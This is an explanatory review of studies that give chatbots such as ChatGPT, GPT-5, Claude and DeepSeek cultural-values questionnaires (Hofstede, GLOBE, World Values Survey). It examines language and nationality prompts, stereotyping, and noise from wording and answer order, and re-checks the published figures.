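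Asking the questions in French made a much bigger difference. ChatGPT's score for gender egalitarianism rose from 3.14 to 4.04 and its assertiveness score from 3.27 to 4.10. Bard's performance orientation score fell from 4.58 to 3.58. Based on the published scores, the distance between the English and French results was 1.64 for ChatGPT and 1.70 for Bard. For each chatbot, this was greater than the distance to its nearest society.

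The change moved both chatbots further from France. ChatGPT's distance grew from 2.08 to 2.61, and Bard's from 1.59 to 2.17. In French, ChatGPT's nearest society was the Black South African sample, at a distance of 0.92.

Some of the change may come from the translation, which the researchers based on GLOBE's French questionnaire. The question about influence mentions a person's contribution to society in English but contributions to the company in French. The French version also asks whether subordinates should obey their boss, rather than followers their leaders, and gives "cerebral" as the opposite of "physical". These questions count toward power distance and gender egalitarianism, two of the scores that changed most for ChatGPT.

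The preprint nevertheless reports that the regression gives the same result in French. That seems to be true for ChatGPT: countries with English as a main language were 0.52 closer, and competitiveness had about the same effect as in English. For Bard, ten of the twelve estimates in the French regression match the English ones to three decimal places, which is hardly possible given how much the underlying scores had changed. The researchers probably reused most of Bard's English distances by mistake, so the preprint doesn't show that Bard's result holds in French.

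### What the chatbots described

Messner and colleagues chose GLOBE's practice questions over its value questions because, they say, a language model hopefully has no desires based on ideals or values. This reason is sensible, and a chatbot can also answer practice questions without claiming to want anything. Researchers who study people sometimes prefer the value questions. *Cultural tightness and scientific capacity*, a study of COVID-19 outcomes, used GLOBE's value scores on the grounds that many influences other than values shape a society's practices.

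The paper compares the chatbots only with societies' practice scores, but it describes the results in terms of values. Its abstract calls the 39 items "value questions" and says the chatbots are closest to "the values of English-speaking countries". Societies' value scores mostly run opposite to their practice scores, so a chatbot that is close to Australia's practices could be quite far from Australia's values.

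The term "cultural self-perception" has a similar problem. In the original form, managers answer questions about "your society", but the chatbot prompts name no society. Bard's scores would be a self-perception only if Bard regarded the society it described as its own, and nothing in the prompts or answers suggests that it did.

The paper argues that a chatbot is comparable to a society because it learned from the writing of many people. That is a fair reason not to treat it as a single respondent, but a mixture of writers from dozens of countries isn't a society either. What they wrote about people in general may also be inaccurate, which matters because ten of the 39 questions ask what people are generally like, such as how generous or tough they are. Such beliefs can be wrong even when a whole nation shares them. *Conceptual and methodological issues in the study of the personality-and-culture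 relationship* describes research in which Canadians and Americans held nearly opposite stereotypes of themselves, but the average personality profiles of the two countries did not differ when people rated a fellow citizen they knew well.

What the study measured is more accurately called a description of an unnamed society. This can still matter in practice, because if a chatbot assumes a society with moderate hierarchy and fairly loose family ties whenever a user doesn't specify one, its advice may suit some users better than others. *PLURAL* (2026) partly tests this by having a second model score written text on the nine GLOBE dimensions.

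Messner and colleagues wrote that nobody yet knew whether researchers can survey a language model with rating scales as they survey people. They also left open whether a chatbot can take on another cultural identity when told to. Messner later used language models to estimate the cultural practices of 216 countries and territories. This is a better use of the questions because each answer is about a particular place, and researchers can check it where a human survey exists.

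## Asking in other languages or in the role of another nationality

Most studies give chatbots the questionnaire in English. A researcher can translate it without naming a nationality, to test whether the default profile depends on the language, or name a nationality, to test whether the chatbot can portray people from that country. Many studies make both changes at once, for example by telling a chatbot in Chinese to answer as a Chinese person. These studies also have to test each change separately to find out which one affected the answers.

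### Early tests of ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Llama 2

*Assessing Cross-Cultural Alignment between ChatGPT and Human Societies* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) put the 24 VSM questions to ChatGPT a few months after its release. The questions asked about average Americans, Chinese, Germans, Japanese and Spaniards, in English and in each country's own language. Because every question named a nationality, the study tested how ChatGPT portrays each nationality and didn't measure its default profile.

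For each country, they compared ChatGPT's six dimension scores with the published ones using Spearman's rank correlation. The correlation is 1 if both sets rank the dimensions in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite.

| Country | English, "For an average …" | Country's own language | English, "In the … culture setting" |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.70 | – | 0.41 |
| China | −0.77 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
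| Germany | −0.66 | 0.20 | −0.14 |
| Japan | −0.06 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Spain | 0.26 | 0.32 | −0.06 |

Later papers disagree about whether this study found an effect of language. It did find one, since the match was better in the country's own language for all four countries outside the United States. But the evidence is weak. With only six pairs of scores, a correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, and none did. For China, rewording the English question also brought most of the improvement that switching to Chinese did.

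Cao and colleagues also concluded that ChatGPT matched American culture best. They set all the scoring constants to zero, and the order of the six dimensions depends on those constants. With Luther and Brown's constants, the correlation for the United States falls to 0.49, and the correlation for Japan, when the questions are asked in English, rises to 0.66.

A third conclusion, that English flattens the differences between cultures, doesn't fit the paper's own scores. Across the four other countries, the gap between the highest and lowest scores was the same in English as in the countries' own languages on three dimensions, larger in English on one, and smaller on two.

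Masoud and colleagues tested Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models* (first released in 2023, published in 2025). They compared the United States, China and the Arab countries. In one test they asked the questions in English, Chinese and Arabic without naming a nationality, using each language to represent a country. In the other they asked in English and named the nationality.

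Their measure, Kendall's tau, compares the order of the three countries on each dimension with the published order. Three countries form three pairs, so if there are no ties, tau is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by three.

Averaged over the dimensions, GPT-4 scored 0.11 in both tests. GPT-3.5 scored −0.06 in the language-only test and −0.39 in the nationality test. Llama 2, which was given only the nationality test, scored −0.73. Ranking the countries at random would usually give an average between about −0.5 and 0.5. Only Llama 2 scored outside that range, doing worse than random guessing.

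The paper credits GPT-4 with a good grasp of Chinese culture because the model put China in the right position on four of the six dimensions. Random rankings would do at least that well about one time in ten. With three models and three regions, one such result isn't surprising.

### Language against nationality in ten models

Rigouts Terryn and Bulté's *LLMs and Cultural Values* is the largest comparison of changing the language and assigning a nationality. They gave ten models 63 questions, 24 from the VSM and 39 from the World Values Survey, in 11 languages. They paired each language with one country, such as Portuguese with Brazil and Arabic with Egypt or the Arab countries. Each model answered each version of each question up to 12 times, giving 332,640 replies in total.

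The researchers dropped the version that gave the models no role, because the models kept switching between answering as a person and answering as an AI. When asked how important leisure time is, GPT-4 replied either "very important" or "not at all important", explaining in the second case that an AI doesn't need leisure. In the language-only version, the researchers therefore asked for the perspective of "a human". In the other two, they asked for the perspective of, say, a Brazilian person, in Portuguese or in English.

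The table shows the correlation across countries between the models' scores and the published scores, averaged over the ten models. The scoring constants do not affect these correlations.

| | Own language only | Own language and nationality | English and nationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Indulgence | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Power distance | −0.04 | 0.26 | 0.62 |
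| Long-term orientation | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| Masculinity | −0.07 | 0.06 | 0.37 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| **Average of the six dimensions** | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| **Average of 23 World Values Survey questions** | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.44 |

Changing only the language had very little effect on most dimensions. Individualism was a partial exception, but the models differed widely on it, from 0.79 for GPT-4o to −0.31 for Mistral Large. Naming the nationality helped much more, and most in English. On the Hofstede dimensions, models on average portrayed Brazilians better in English than in Portuguese.

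Changing the language changed the models' answers, but mostly in ways unrelated to the countries. For example, their answers on whether persistent effort is the surest way to results varied about three times as much across the 11 languages as across the 11 nationalities they were asked to play in English. Translation may be part of the reason. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté noticed that the official German version of a World Values Survey question about casual sex refers to frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships, which is narrower than the English.

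The correlations in the table show whether a model gets the countries' relative positions roughly right on a single question. A model can do that and still give every country answers that look German overall. To check for this, the researchers also compared each role's pattern of answers across the 23 World Values Survey questions with those of real people in all 11 countries.

When models answered in English as a Dutch person, they matched Dutch people very well (0.92). As an Indian person, they matched Americans (0.72) much better than Indians (0.20). In the Arab role they moved furthest from the usual Western pattern, but they matched Iranians (0.67) and Turks (0.62) better than Egyptians (0.48). Egypt's figure is based on fewer questions because its survey left out four about sex and homosexuality. Even so, the models seem to have portrayed the Middle East in general rather than Egypt.

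On this measure, naming the nationality in the country's own language did about as well as naming it in English (0.57 and 0.55). According to the abstract of the version published in July 2026, combining language and nationality is no more effective than naming a nationality in English.

### Six models in English and Chinese

Luther and Brown's companion paper tests the two changes on four OpenAI models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5) and on DeepSeek's V3 and V3.1. Each model took the VSM in English and in Simplified Chinese, as an average person, an average American and an average Chinese person, with 20 runs of each.

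With English questions and no assigned nationality, the models' answers were on average 225 points from China's published scores. Asking in Chinese reduced the gap to 191 points, and also assigning Chinese nationality reduced it to 177. Assigning the nationality in English gave the smallest gap, 158 points.

Most of the gain from asking in Chinese came from GPT-4.1, which moved 151 points closer to China. GPT-4 moved 100 points further away, and the other four models moved between 10 and 65 points closer.

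These distances depend on the scoring constants. The next table avoids this dependence by comparing each model's default answers with its American and Chinese answers in the same language. The figures are recalculated from the scores in the paper.

| Default profile of | In English: to its American answers | In English: to its Chinese answers | In Chinese: to its American answers | In Chinese: to its Chinese answers |
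|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54 | 303 | 89 | 174 |
| GPT-4o | 37 | 107 | 49 | 83 |
| GPT-4 | 80 | 141 | 82 | 83 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 65 | 170 | 78 | 76 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 100 | 178 | 102 | 85 |
| GPT-4.1 | 75 | 195 | 116 | 57 |

In English, all six models' default answers were much closer to the answers they gave as an American than to those they gave as a Chinese person. In Chinese, this was true only of GPT-5 and GPT-4o. GPT-4.1's default answers were closer to its answers as a Chinese person, and the other three models' were about halfway between. Those three include DeepSeek-V3.1, because 20 runs are too few to draw much from its 17-point difference. The default therefore depends on the language, and a study that uses only English will tend to overstate how American these models are for people who write in Chinese.

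Zhong, Yun and Sun (2024), in *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs*, had already found that one model can express different values in English and Chinese. But the direction of the difference isn't predictable. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* used personal dilemmas instead of a survey and found that asking in the user's own language made Claude's replies more collectivist and Gemini's more individualist. The country the user named had a large effect on all three of the study's chatbots.

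### Why nationality counts for less outside English

In Luther and Brown's data, the answers a model gave as an American and as a Chinese person were on average 198 points apart in English and 123 in Chinese. The gap was smaller in Chinese for all six models. The two countries' published scores are 237 points apart.

Asseri and Asseri found the same thing with Arabic when they gave JEV its 12 Saudi and 12 American characters. They measured it in two ways that cancel the constants. Write $d$ for JEV's average Saudi score minus its average American score on the six dimensions, and $h$ for the same difference in the published scores. Then

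$$s = \frac{d\cdot h}{\lVert h\rVert^2}, \qquad D = \frac{\lVert d-h\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

The share $s$ measures how far JEV moves in the right direction, where 1 is the full published difference. The discrepancy $D$ also counts movement in wrong directions. It is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for a model that treats Saudis and Americans alike.

In English, $s$ was high, at 0.87, but $D$ was 0.62. JEV got the direction of the gap right on power distance, individualism, uncertainty avoidance and indulgence, but it made the indulgence gap nearly three times too large. On long-term orientation it reversed the order of the countries, scoring its Saudis 33 points below its Americans, while the published Saudi score is 10 points higher. In Arabic, $s$ fell to 0.62 and $D$ hardly changed.

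To find out which part of the prompt was responsible, Asseri and Asseri mixed languages within it. Putting the survey questions in Arabic lowered the share by about 30 percentage points, while translating only the character description lowered it by about 4, which could be chance. On two statements, about avoiding two bosses and never breaking company rules, the difference between Saudis and Americans disappeared in Arabic. They used only one Arabic translation, so the cause could be the language or the translator's choices.

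Asking in Arabic without naming a nationality didn't make JEV's answers more Saudi. In the main set-up, switching from English to Arabic moved the answers in the Saudi direction on only one of six dimensions. Researchers therefore can't treat a language as a substitute for a country, which Masoud and colleagues did in one of their tests.

Adding detail to the character also weakened the effect of nationality. In English, the share fell from 96 percent when the description gave only a country to 85 percent when it added a gender and an age group. Age shifted the scores about as much as nationality did. People who use models to simulate survey respondents usually give several such details, so their results are likely to show weaker national differences.

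### Eight chatbots in six national roles

Luther and Brown questioned eight chatbots only in English but asked them to answer in the role of six nationalities. For each chatbot, they added up the distances between its default answers and each of the six countries, then the distances between its answers in each national role and that role's country. The second total was lower for seven of the eight chatbots.

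Some of the published percentages are wrong because the paper divides the change by the total after prompting instead of the total before. DeepSeek-V3.1's total fell from 1,037 to 792, a drop of 23.6 percent, but the paper reports 30.87 percent. The error overstates every improvement and understates Llama 3.1's deterioration. The paper's percentages for each country are correct.

| Chatbot | Total, no nationality | Total, nationality named | Fall as published | Correct fall |
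|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 1,234 | 931 | 32.51% | 24.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1,037 | 792 | 30.87% | 23.6% |
| GPT-5 | 1,174 | 1,006 | 16.7% | 14.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1,215 | 1,050 | 15.74% | 13.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1,011 | 896 | 12.75% | 11.3% |
| GPT-4 | 710 | 668 | 6.3% | 5.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1,015 | 978 | 3.72% | 3.6% |
| Llama 3.1 | 699 | 962 | −27.33% | −37.6% |

Even with a smaller total, most of the portrayals did not match the intended country best. Eight chatbots each played six nationalities, and only 15 of the 48 portrayals were closer to the named country than to any of the other five. Guessing would give about eight. The chatbots succeeded four times out of eight for each of the United States, India and Iran, twice for Japan, once for China (Claude Opus 4) and never for France.

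All eight French portrayals were nearer to the United States than to France. This doesn't depend much on the constants. If one sets them so that the midpoints match those of the six countries, it still holds for all eight, though only just for Llama 3.1. Luther and Brown take this as a sign that the chatbots represent the United States as the dominant culture in the West.

France's published power distance score is 68 and the American score is 40, so French people appear to accept hierarchy much more than Americans do. Six of the eight chatbots reversed this, giving their French person a lower score than their American. On uncertainty avoidance, where France scores 40 points above the United States, no chatbot put the gap at more than 26. In total, the chatbots' French and American answers were 80 points apart on average, about half the published distance of 165.

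Studies with the World Values Survey have had similarly mixed results. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, an early test, found that telling a model to answer as a person of a given nationality can reproduce meaningful cultural differences. In *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026), naming the country brought every tested model's answers closer to that country's but left a clear gap. Software that searched for better instructions narrowed the gap further for some models but not all.

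*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 101 questions. It compared the models' answers when they played a person from a country, replied to a user from that country, and predicted how people there would answer. Naming the country often changed the answers a lot, but not always toward the answers real people there gave.

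### Understanding, stereotype or recall

When a chatbot's Japanese answers come close to Japan's scores, it may have learned from its training text how Japanese people tend to think. Or it may be applying a stereotype that happens to fit, or using published scores from that text. Cao and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't tell whether the survey was in ChatGPT's training data.

If the chatbots were simply recalling Hofstede's scores, their answers would match them more closely. Japan's masculinity score of 95 is one of the most striking in his data, yet only two of Luther and Brown's eight chatbots scored higher on masculinity when answering as a Japanese person than by default. Four scored lower and two stayed the same. A chatbot recalling his scores also wouldn't have put the French below the Americans on power distance.

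The chatbots may still have memorized the scores. But to turn a memorized masculinity score of 95 into survey answers, a chatbot would have to infer that the questions about recognition, promotion, pleasant colleagues and a desirable place to live count toward masculinity, and which answers raise the score.

The Culture Factor came close to testing this. In 2023 it had GPT-4 answer the Culture Compass as a typical person from each of several countries. For a Finnish role, it first gave the chatbot a long explanation of the six dimensions, with some countries' scores as examples. The answers became more extreme but no more accurate. This was one role in one conversation, and the company sells cultural training and tools, so it has an interest in finding that chatbots do badly. The chatbot's average over all the roles was closest to Canada, but that average depends on which countries the company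 chose, so it isn't a default profile.

A researcher could test recall more directly by asking the chatbot for Japan's masculinity score in a separate conversation. If it gives 95 but its Japanese answers produce a score of 30, it isn't using that number to answer the survey. The researcher could also compare its answers with country averages that aren't in any textbook, such as the single-question averages in Gerlach and Eriksson's data. A chatbot that matches those equally well is probably not relying on remembered scores.

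Stereotypes explain more of the results. A chatbot relying on them should do best on topics where countries have well-known reputations, exaggerate the differences, and treat neighboring countries as alike. In Rigouts Terryn and Bulté's study, the models matched people best on individualism, the importance of religion, and the acceptability of sex before marriage. They did worst on questions such as the importance of politics, where few people have a clear idea of how, say, Brazilians differ from Turks.

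GPT-5's scores in Luther and Brown's study show the other two signs. Because of the constants, only the differences between roles matter here.

| GPT-5 as a person from | Power distance (published) | Individualism (published) | Indulgence (published) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 10 (40) | 88 (91) | 92 (68) |
| France | 57 (68) | 92 (71) | 80 (48) |
| Japan | 84 (54) | −4 (46) | −11 (42) |
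| China | 88 (80) | −1 (20) | −12 (24) |
| India | 94 (77) | 9 (48) | −7 (26) |
| Iran | 101 (58) | 13 (41) | 1 (40) |

GPT-5 seems to have one profile for Western countries and another for all others. It puts Japan 92 points below the United States on individualism, about twice the published gap of 45. Over all six dimensions, its Japanese and Chinese answers are 66 points apart, compared with 162 in the published scores.

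Some stereotypes appear in the text of the replies. When Rigouts Terryn and Bulté asked Gemini to describe an ideal job as a Dutch person, it described leading bicycle tours past windmills, tulip fields and cheese factories. Llama sometimes began its Russian answers with "Comrade". In Cao and colleagues' study, ChatGPT said in English that personal time is of utmost importance to the Japanese and gave "ikigai", which means something that makes life worth living, as a Japanese name for work-life balance. In Japanese, it rated personal time two points less important.

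GPT-4 did better than its successor. When answering as a Japanese person, it scored within six points of Japan on power distance, individualism and indulgence, and it was one of the two chatbots whose masculinity score rose. These results could come from understanding Japan or from recalling answers in the training data. A chatbot would give better evidence of understanding if it got countries right where their reputation is misleading, on questions it can't have seen answered.

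### A poor portrayal is not the same as a biased default

When Luther and Brown told eight chatbots to be French, five gave answers that were further from Hofstede's scores for France than their answers without the role. The chatbots' American defaults can't fully explain this, because if they were the only influence, the answers would have stayed where they were or moved part of the way to France. The five chatbots responded to the instruction but misrepresented French culture, at least by Hofstede's scores.

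DeepSeek-V3 is a better example of a model's default answers persisting when it is given a nationality. In Chinese, its uncertainty avoidance and indulgence scores were exactly the same whether it answered as an average person, an American or a Chinese person. When Luther and Brown told it in Chinese to answer as a Chinese person, its scores were 63 points from those of the United States and 243 from China's. Its English default was slightly further from the United States, at 69. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) also found a DeepSeek model surprisingly indulgent in Chinese, although it reported that the two Chinese models it tested reflected Chinese values well overall.

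A chatbot can also do a poor job of portraying the country that its default answers resemble. In English, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 all gave default answers close to those of the United States, but moved more than 40 points further away when told to be American. Luther and Brown say that such models had little room to improve, which would explain why their answers didn't get closer but not why they moved away. GPT-5's answers as an average person were already more indulgent than those of real Americans, and its answers as an American were far more indulgent still. GPT-5 seems to caricature a culture that its default answers match fairly well.

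Users who ask for advice without mentioning a country get the chatbot's default answers, and may never notice that these suit Americans better. A company that uses a chatbot to simulate French customers needs an accurate portrayal of French people, which a neutral default wouldn't provide. In Luther and Brown's eight-chatbot study, naming the user's nationality, an often suggested remedy for a biased default, would have made the match worse for most chatbots with French users and for Llama 3.1 with users from five of the six countries.

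## Checking whether the answers hold when the test is repeated or reworded

Luther and Brown gave each chatbot the VSM 50 times, but in the default condition they always told it to be "an average person". The repeats show how much chance affects the answers to that wording, but not whether "a typical human being" would have produced a different profile and a different nearest country. A researcher who wants to name a country has to check the effects of both chance and wording, and also needs to know how large the differences the test is meant to detect are.

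### Chance, wording and differences between models

Nguyen and Ahmad measured all three for 12 models in 2026. They used ten World Values Survey questions, on subjects such as happiness, abortion and trust, rather than the Hofstede or GLOBE questions. Their figures therefore indicate what could go wrong with those two surveys but don't measure it.

For each model and question, they calculated two standard deviations. The sampling spread comes from asking the question ten times with the same instructions. The wording spread comes from 30 versions of the instructions, which combined ten descriptions of the respondent ("an average person", "a typical individual", "a world citizen" and so on) with a neutral, a friendly or a combative tone. The survey question itself stayed the same. For each question they also calculated the standard deviation of the models' average answers, which they treat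 as the cultural signal. The noise-to-signal ratio for model $m$ and question $q$ is

$$\text{NSR}(m,q) = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}(m,q) + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}(m,q)}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}(q)}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ is the sampling spread and $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$ the wording spread.

In an invented example, a chatbot answers 2 seven times and 3 three times in ten repeats, a standard deviation of 0.48. Over the 30 versions of the instructions, it answers 2 to 24 of them and 3 to the other six, a standard deviation of 0.41. The average answers of the 12 models have a standard deviation of 0.70. The ratio is (0.48 + 0.41) / 0.70, or 1.27. A ratio above 1 means that the noise in a single answer is larger than the typical difference between models.

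The ratio was above 1 in 49 of the 117 combinations of model and question that had one, and above 2 in 14. GPT-4o failed on six of its ten questions, while the smaller GPT-4o mini failed on two. Changing only the tone moved Mistral 7B by 2.4 units on the survey's two-dimensional map of cultures, a distance comparable to those between countries. The broad pattern still held. With neutral instructions, all ten models that answered enough questions to get a position landed in the half of the map associated with self-expression, as earlier GPT models had, but the test couldn't place them precisely within that half.

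The count of 49 failures depends on how one combines the noise from chance with the noise from wording. Nguyen and Ahmad add the two standard deviations, which they describe as a conservative upper bound. If the two kinds of noise are independent, it is more accurate to square the standard deviations, add them and take the square root. Recalculating that way from the paper's full table gives about 37 failures, and three for GPT-4o instead of six.

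The nine small open models had a median ratio of 1.05, compared with 0.46 for the three hosted models. But the study understated the hosted models' sampling noise, most clearly for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran at deterministic settings. GPT-4o's ratio may err in the other direction. The paper's description of the models indicates that GPT-4o kept its default temperature while the wording varied. If so, its wording spread already includes some chance variation, which the formula counts twice. Running each wording several times would have separated the effect of wording from chance.

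A more basic limit is that the formula measures noise relative to the spread between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer about homosexuality under 25 of the 29 alternative instructions, yet its ratio was still well within the acceptable range, at 0.57, because the models' averages on that question are far apart. Adding one model whose answers differ greatly from the rest would make all the others look more reliable. For a claim about which country a model is nearest to, it is more useful to compare the noise with the differences between countries' averages on the question.

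The ratio also describes a single answer. Averaging many runs would shrink the sampling part of the noise, though not the wording part.

### Refusals and the question about God

Three of the 120 combinations have no ratio because the model refused too often. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, refused under all 30 instructions to say how justifiable homosexuality or abortion is. Counting those refusals as a spread of zero would make the model look most reliable on questions it never answered. The refusals also remove some of the subjects on which countries differ most.

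Partial refusals remain a problem even with these three combinations left out. The highest ratio in the study, 5.56, is for the Arabic-oriented AceGPT on abortion. It is based on only five of the ten repeats and nine of the 30 instructions, because the model gave no usable answer to the others. Any reported spread should therefore include the number of answers used to calculate it.

Nguyen and Ahmad first asked about "the role of God" instead of how important God is in the respondent's life, because AceGPT refused to answer the survey's original wording. The reworded question was the noisiest of the ten, with a median ratio of 1.45. When they restored the original wording, the question's median ratio fell to 0.95 and the abortion question became the noisiest. They concluded that rewording can move unreliability instead of removing it.

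That describes the ranking of the questions, but the wording of the abortion question had not changed. It came first because the question about God had improved. The rewording seems mainly to have replaced refusals with erratic answers, since AceGPT gave a usable answer to the original question under only four of the 30 instructions. A researcher who softens the VSM's question on national pride could get the same result without noticing, because the average would look like any other.

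### Stability, extrapolation and steering

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, compare the noise in models' answers with the differences between countries. They tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 opinion questions with four possible answers. In one test they reversed the scale, so that 1 meant "not at all important" instead of "very important". In another they asked for the text of the answer instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, the countries' answers had a standard deviation of 0.114, about a third of a point on the original four-point scale. The changes in format often shifted the models' answers by more than that.

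The researchers found similar instability when models judged pairs of job application letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to sound, for example, individualist or collectivist. Asking for reasons along with the rating changed the results a lot for long-term orientation and almost not at all for power distance. The role assigned to the model also changed the results, although the researchers had expected a hiring manager, a career coach and an applicant to judge the letters alike. That expectation is doubtful, because the instruction placed the hiring manager in an organization "focused on improvement and progress", which is a reason to prefer some letters.

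Khan and colleagues also tested whether a match on a few dimensions predicts a match on the rest. They had the models answer the VSM as people from 65 countries, then grouped the countries by their scores. Groups based on one or two dimensions agreed with the groups based on all six hardly better than chance. The published human scores showed much the same pattern, so it reflects Hofstede's dimensions at least as much as the chatbots. This is a good reason to report all six scores and never to infer an "American" profile from individualism alone.

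To test steering, Khan and colleagues told the models to answer as people from 15 countries. On average, the models' answers were 6.1 times as far from people's answers as the answers of people in different countries were from one another. The figure was 1.9 when the models were given instructions that software had optimized on half the questions. Khan and colleagues conclude that people from another country represent a nation better than a model told to answer as people from that nation.

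The gap is probably exaggerated. The basic instruction told the model to convince readers that a typical person from the country had chosen the answer, which encourages caricature. If the human figures are national averages, as they appear to be, a real person's answers would also be much further from them than the averages are from one another, because each person picks whole-number answers. The optimized result is a fairer measure, but it is still poor.

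Khan and colleagues' last experiment tested the effect of offering a neutral answer. Mazeika and colleagues had made GPT-4o choose between two options and reported that it values lives in some countries above lives in others. When Khan and colleagues added "no preference" to the scale, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison among 11 countries, but a ranking of countries reappeared once they removed it. The forced choices may reveal some real tendency, but a researcher who had used only one of the two scales would have reported either a strong bias or none.

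### Which answer comes first

Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, asked nine models 62 World Values Survey questions in 12 versions each, running every version 25 times. Every model chose an answer more often when it was listed last than when it was listed first. The increase ranged from 5 percent to more than twentyfold, the latter for Llama 3.1 8B. Larger models were more consistent. With the answer order reversed, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave exactly the same distribution of answers on 69 percent of the questions, and the smallest Llama did so on none. Paraphrasing the question and reversing the answers together disrupted responses the most for eight of the nine models, so testing each change separately can understate the problem.

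Most models were also less stable on longer scales, which could make GLOBE's seven-point questions more sensitive to wording than the VSM's five-point ones.

Newer models seem less affected by option order. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), 83 percent of model-question combinations produced the same answer in all 33 draws, even with the options reversed in 12 of them. But GPT-5 mini leaned by up to 23 percentage points toward the option listed last when it had to answer yes or no, and by 16 points toward the option listed first in a more open format. Earlier, *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* found that models leaned toward whichever answer was labeled A. Because the direction varies with the model and the format, no standard correction will work.

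How much reversing the answer options changes a cultural score depends on the survey. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), the reversal shifted a small model's average answer by about a fifth of the scale, which would be 0.8 of a point on the VSM. That shift would cancel out if it affected every question equally, but it would change the score by 28 points if it affected only one question with a weight of 35. GLOBE's four uncertainty avoidance questions all run in the same direction, so a shift of a fifth of the scale would not cancel out and would move the score by 1.2 points. The 62 societies span only 2.5 points on that dimension.

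*Beyond Marginal Distributions* reversed the order of the answer options in half the runs. This cancels a preference for a position in the list, but not a preference for the word "agree".

### Agreeing whatever the statement says

People tend to agree with statements regardless of content, a tendency survey researchers call acquiescence bias. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, cites an estimate that the effect in people is about 10 percent. Braun tested language models on more than 37,000 question variations and found that in English they leaned toward "no" instead. According to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), some current models lean strongly toward "yes" and others strongly toward "no".

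Only the last four VSM questions ask for agreement with a statement. Suppose a chatbot's answers to those four are half a point too close to "strongly agree". Its uncertainty avoidance score would not change, because the formula subtracts one of the statements from another. The formulas for power distance and long-term orientation each include only one of the statements, so both scores would be 12.5 points too high.

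To detect such a lean, a researcher can pair statements with opposite meanings. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, did this with a personality questionnaire that contains both "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". Write $f$ for the average answer to statements that indicate the trait, $r$ for the average answer to those that indicate its opposite, and $c$ for the midpoint of the scale. Then

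$$\text{lean} = \frac{f+r}{2} - c, \qquad \text{trait} = c + \frac{f-r}{2}$$

A chatbot might average 4.0 on the anxious statements and 3.6 on the calm ones, where 5 means full agreement. It would seem anxious if scored only on the first set and calm if scored only on the second. The formulas give a lean of 0.8 toward agreement and a trait score of 3.2, close to the midpoint.

Meyer and colleagues tested 56 models and attributed 81 to 90 percent of the differences between them on five personality traits to this kind of lean, compared with 9 to 16 percent of the differences between people. Some models leaned toward agreement and others away from it, so a general tendency to please the user doesn't explain the result. The ten commercial models leaned less than the open ones but still more than the average person. The study covered personality and attitudes to risk, so the share could be different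 for cultural questions, but it is unlikely to be small enough to ignore without checking.

The VSM has no opposite statements, so a researcher would have to write them and would have no country scores to compare the answers with. They can still show whether a chatbot answers consistently. If it agrees both that employees should never break company rules and that they sometimes should, its answer to the original question is weak evidence of its attitude to rules. Meyer and colleagues suggest a method that takes less work, reversing the scale on half of a questionnaire's items, but nobody has tested it yet.

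### Rankings hold better than scores

Some comparisons hold up better than others when the test is repeated or reworded. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models as raters, distinguishes errors that change the order of the things measured from errors that shift every score up or down. If a friendly tone raises every chatbot's indulgence score by the same amount, their ranking stays the same, but the country closest to each chatbot may change.

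In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models 224 short scenarios, each with two acceptable courses of action, and counted how often a model chose the more secular or emancipative one. The average was 57 percent when the model had to act for a user and 80 percent when it judged someone else's behavior. The models' rankings still agreed across roles, topics, languages and temperatures more than would be expected by chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role, but some models in the middle of the ranking moved by 9 to 14 places.

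Even a stable ranking can reflect the order of the options rather than what the test is meant to measure. In 92 percent of the scenarios that Didenko and colleagues could classify, the choice they counted was the second option, and the order never changed, so a model with a fixed preference for second options would rank high every time. A pilot test had found no substantial effect of order, but its details are no longer available. The researchers plan to repeat the study with both orders.

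### A procedure for a Hofstede or GLOBE test

Before collecting answers, the researcher should write down the exact instructions, the survey edition, the comparison countries, the scoring constants, the distance measure and the rule for naming a nearest country. Khan and colleagues recommend registering such plans publicly, as social scientists often do. Many wordings are defensible, so a researcher who chooses one after seeing the results can find support for naming any of several countries as the nearest.

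The main test should keep the survey's original questions and vary the instructions, for example by using ten descriptions of the respondent in different tones, each with the answer options in both orders. *QSTN* can generate many such variations automatically. Five runs of each combination would require 2,400 answers for the VSM's 24 questions, twice as many as Luther and Brown collected for each default profile. Paraphrased questions and opposite statements belong in a separate test, since the human scores refer to the original wording.

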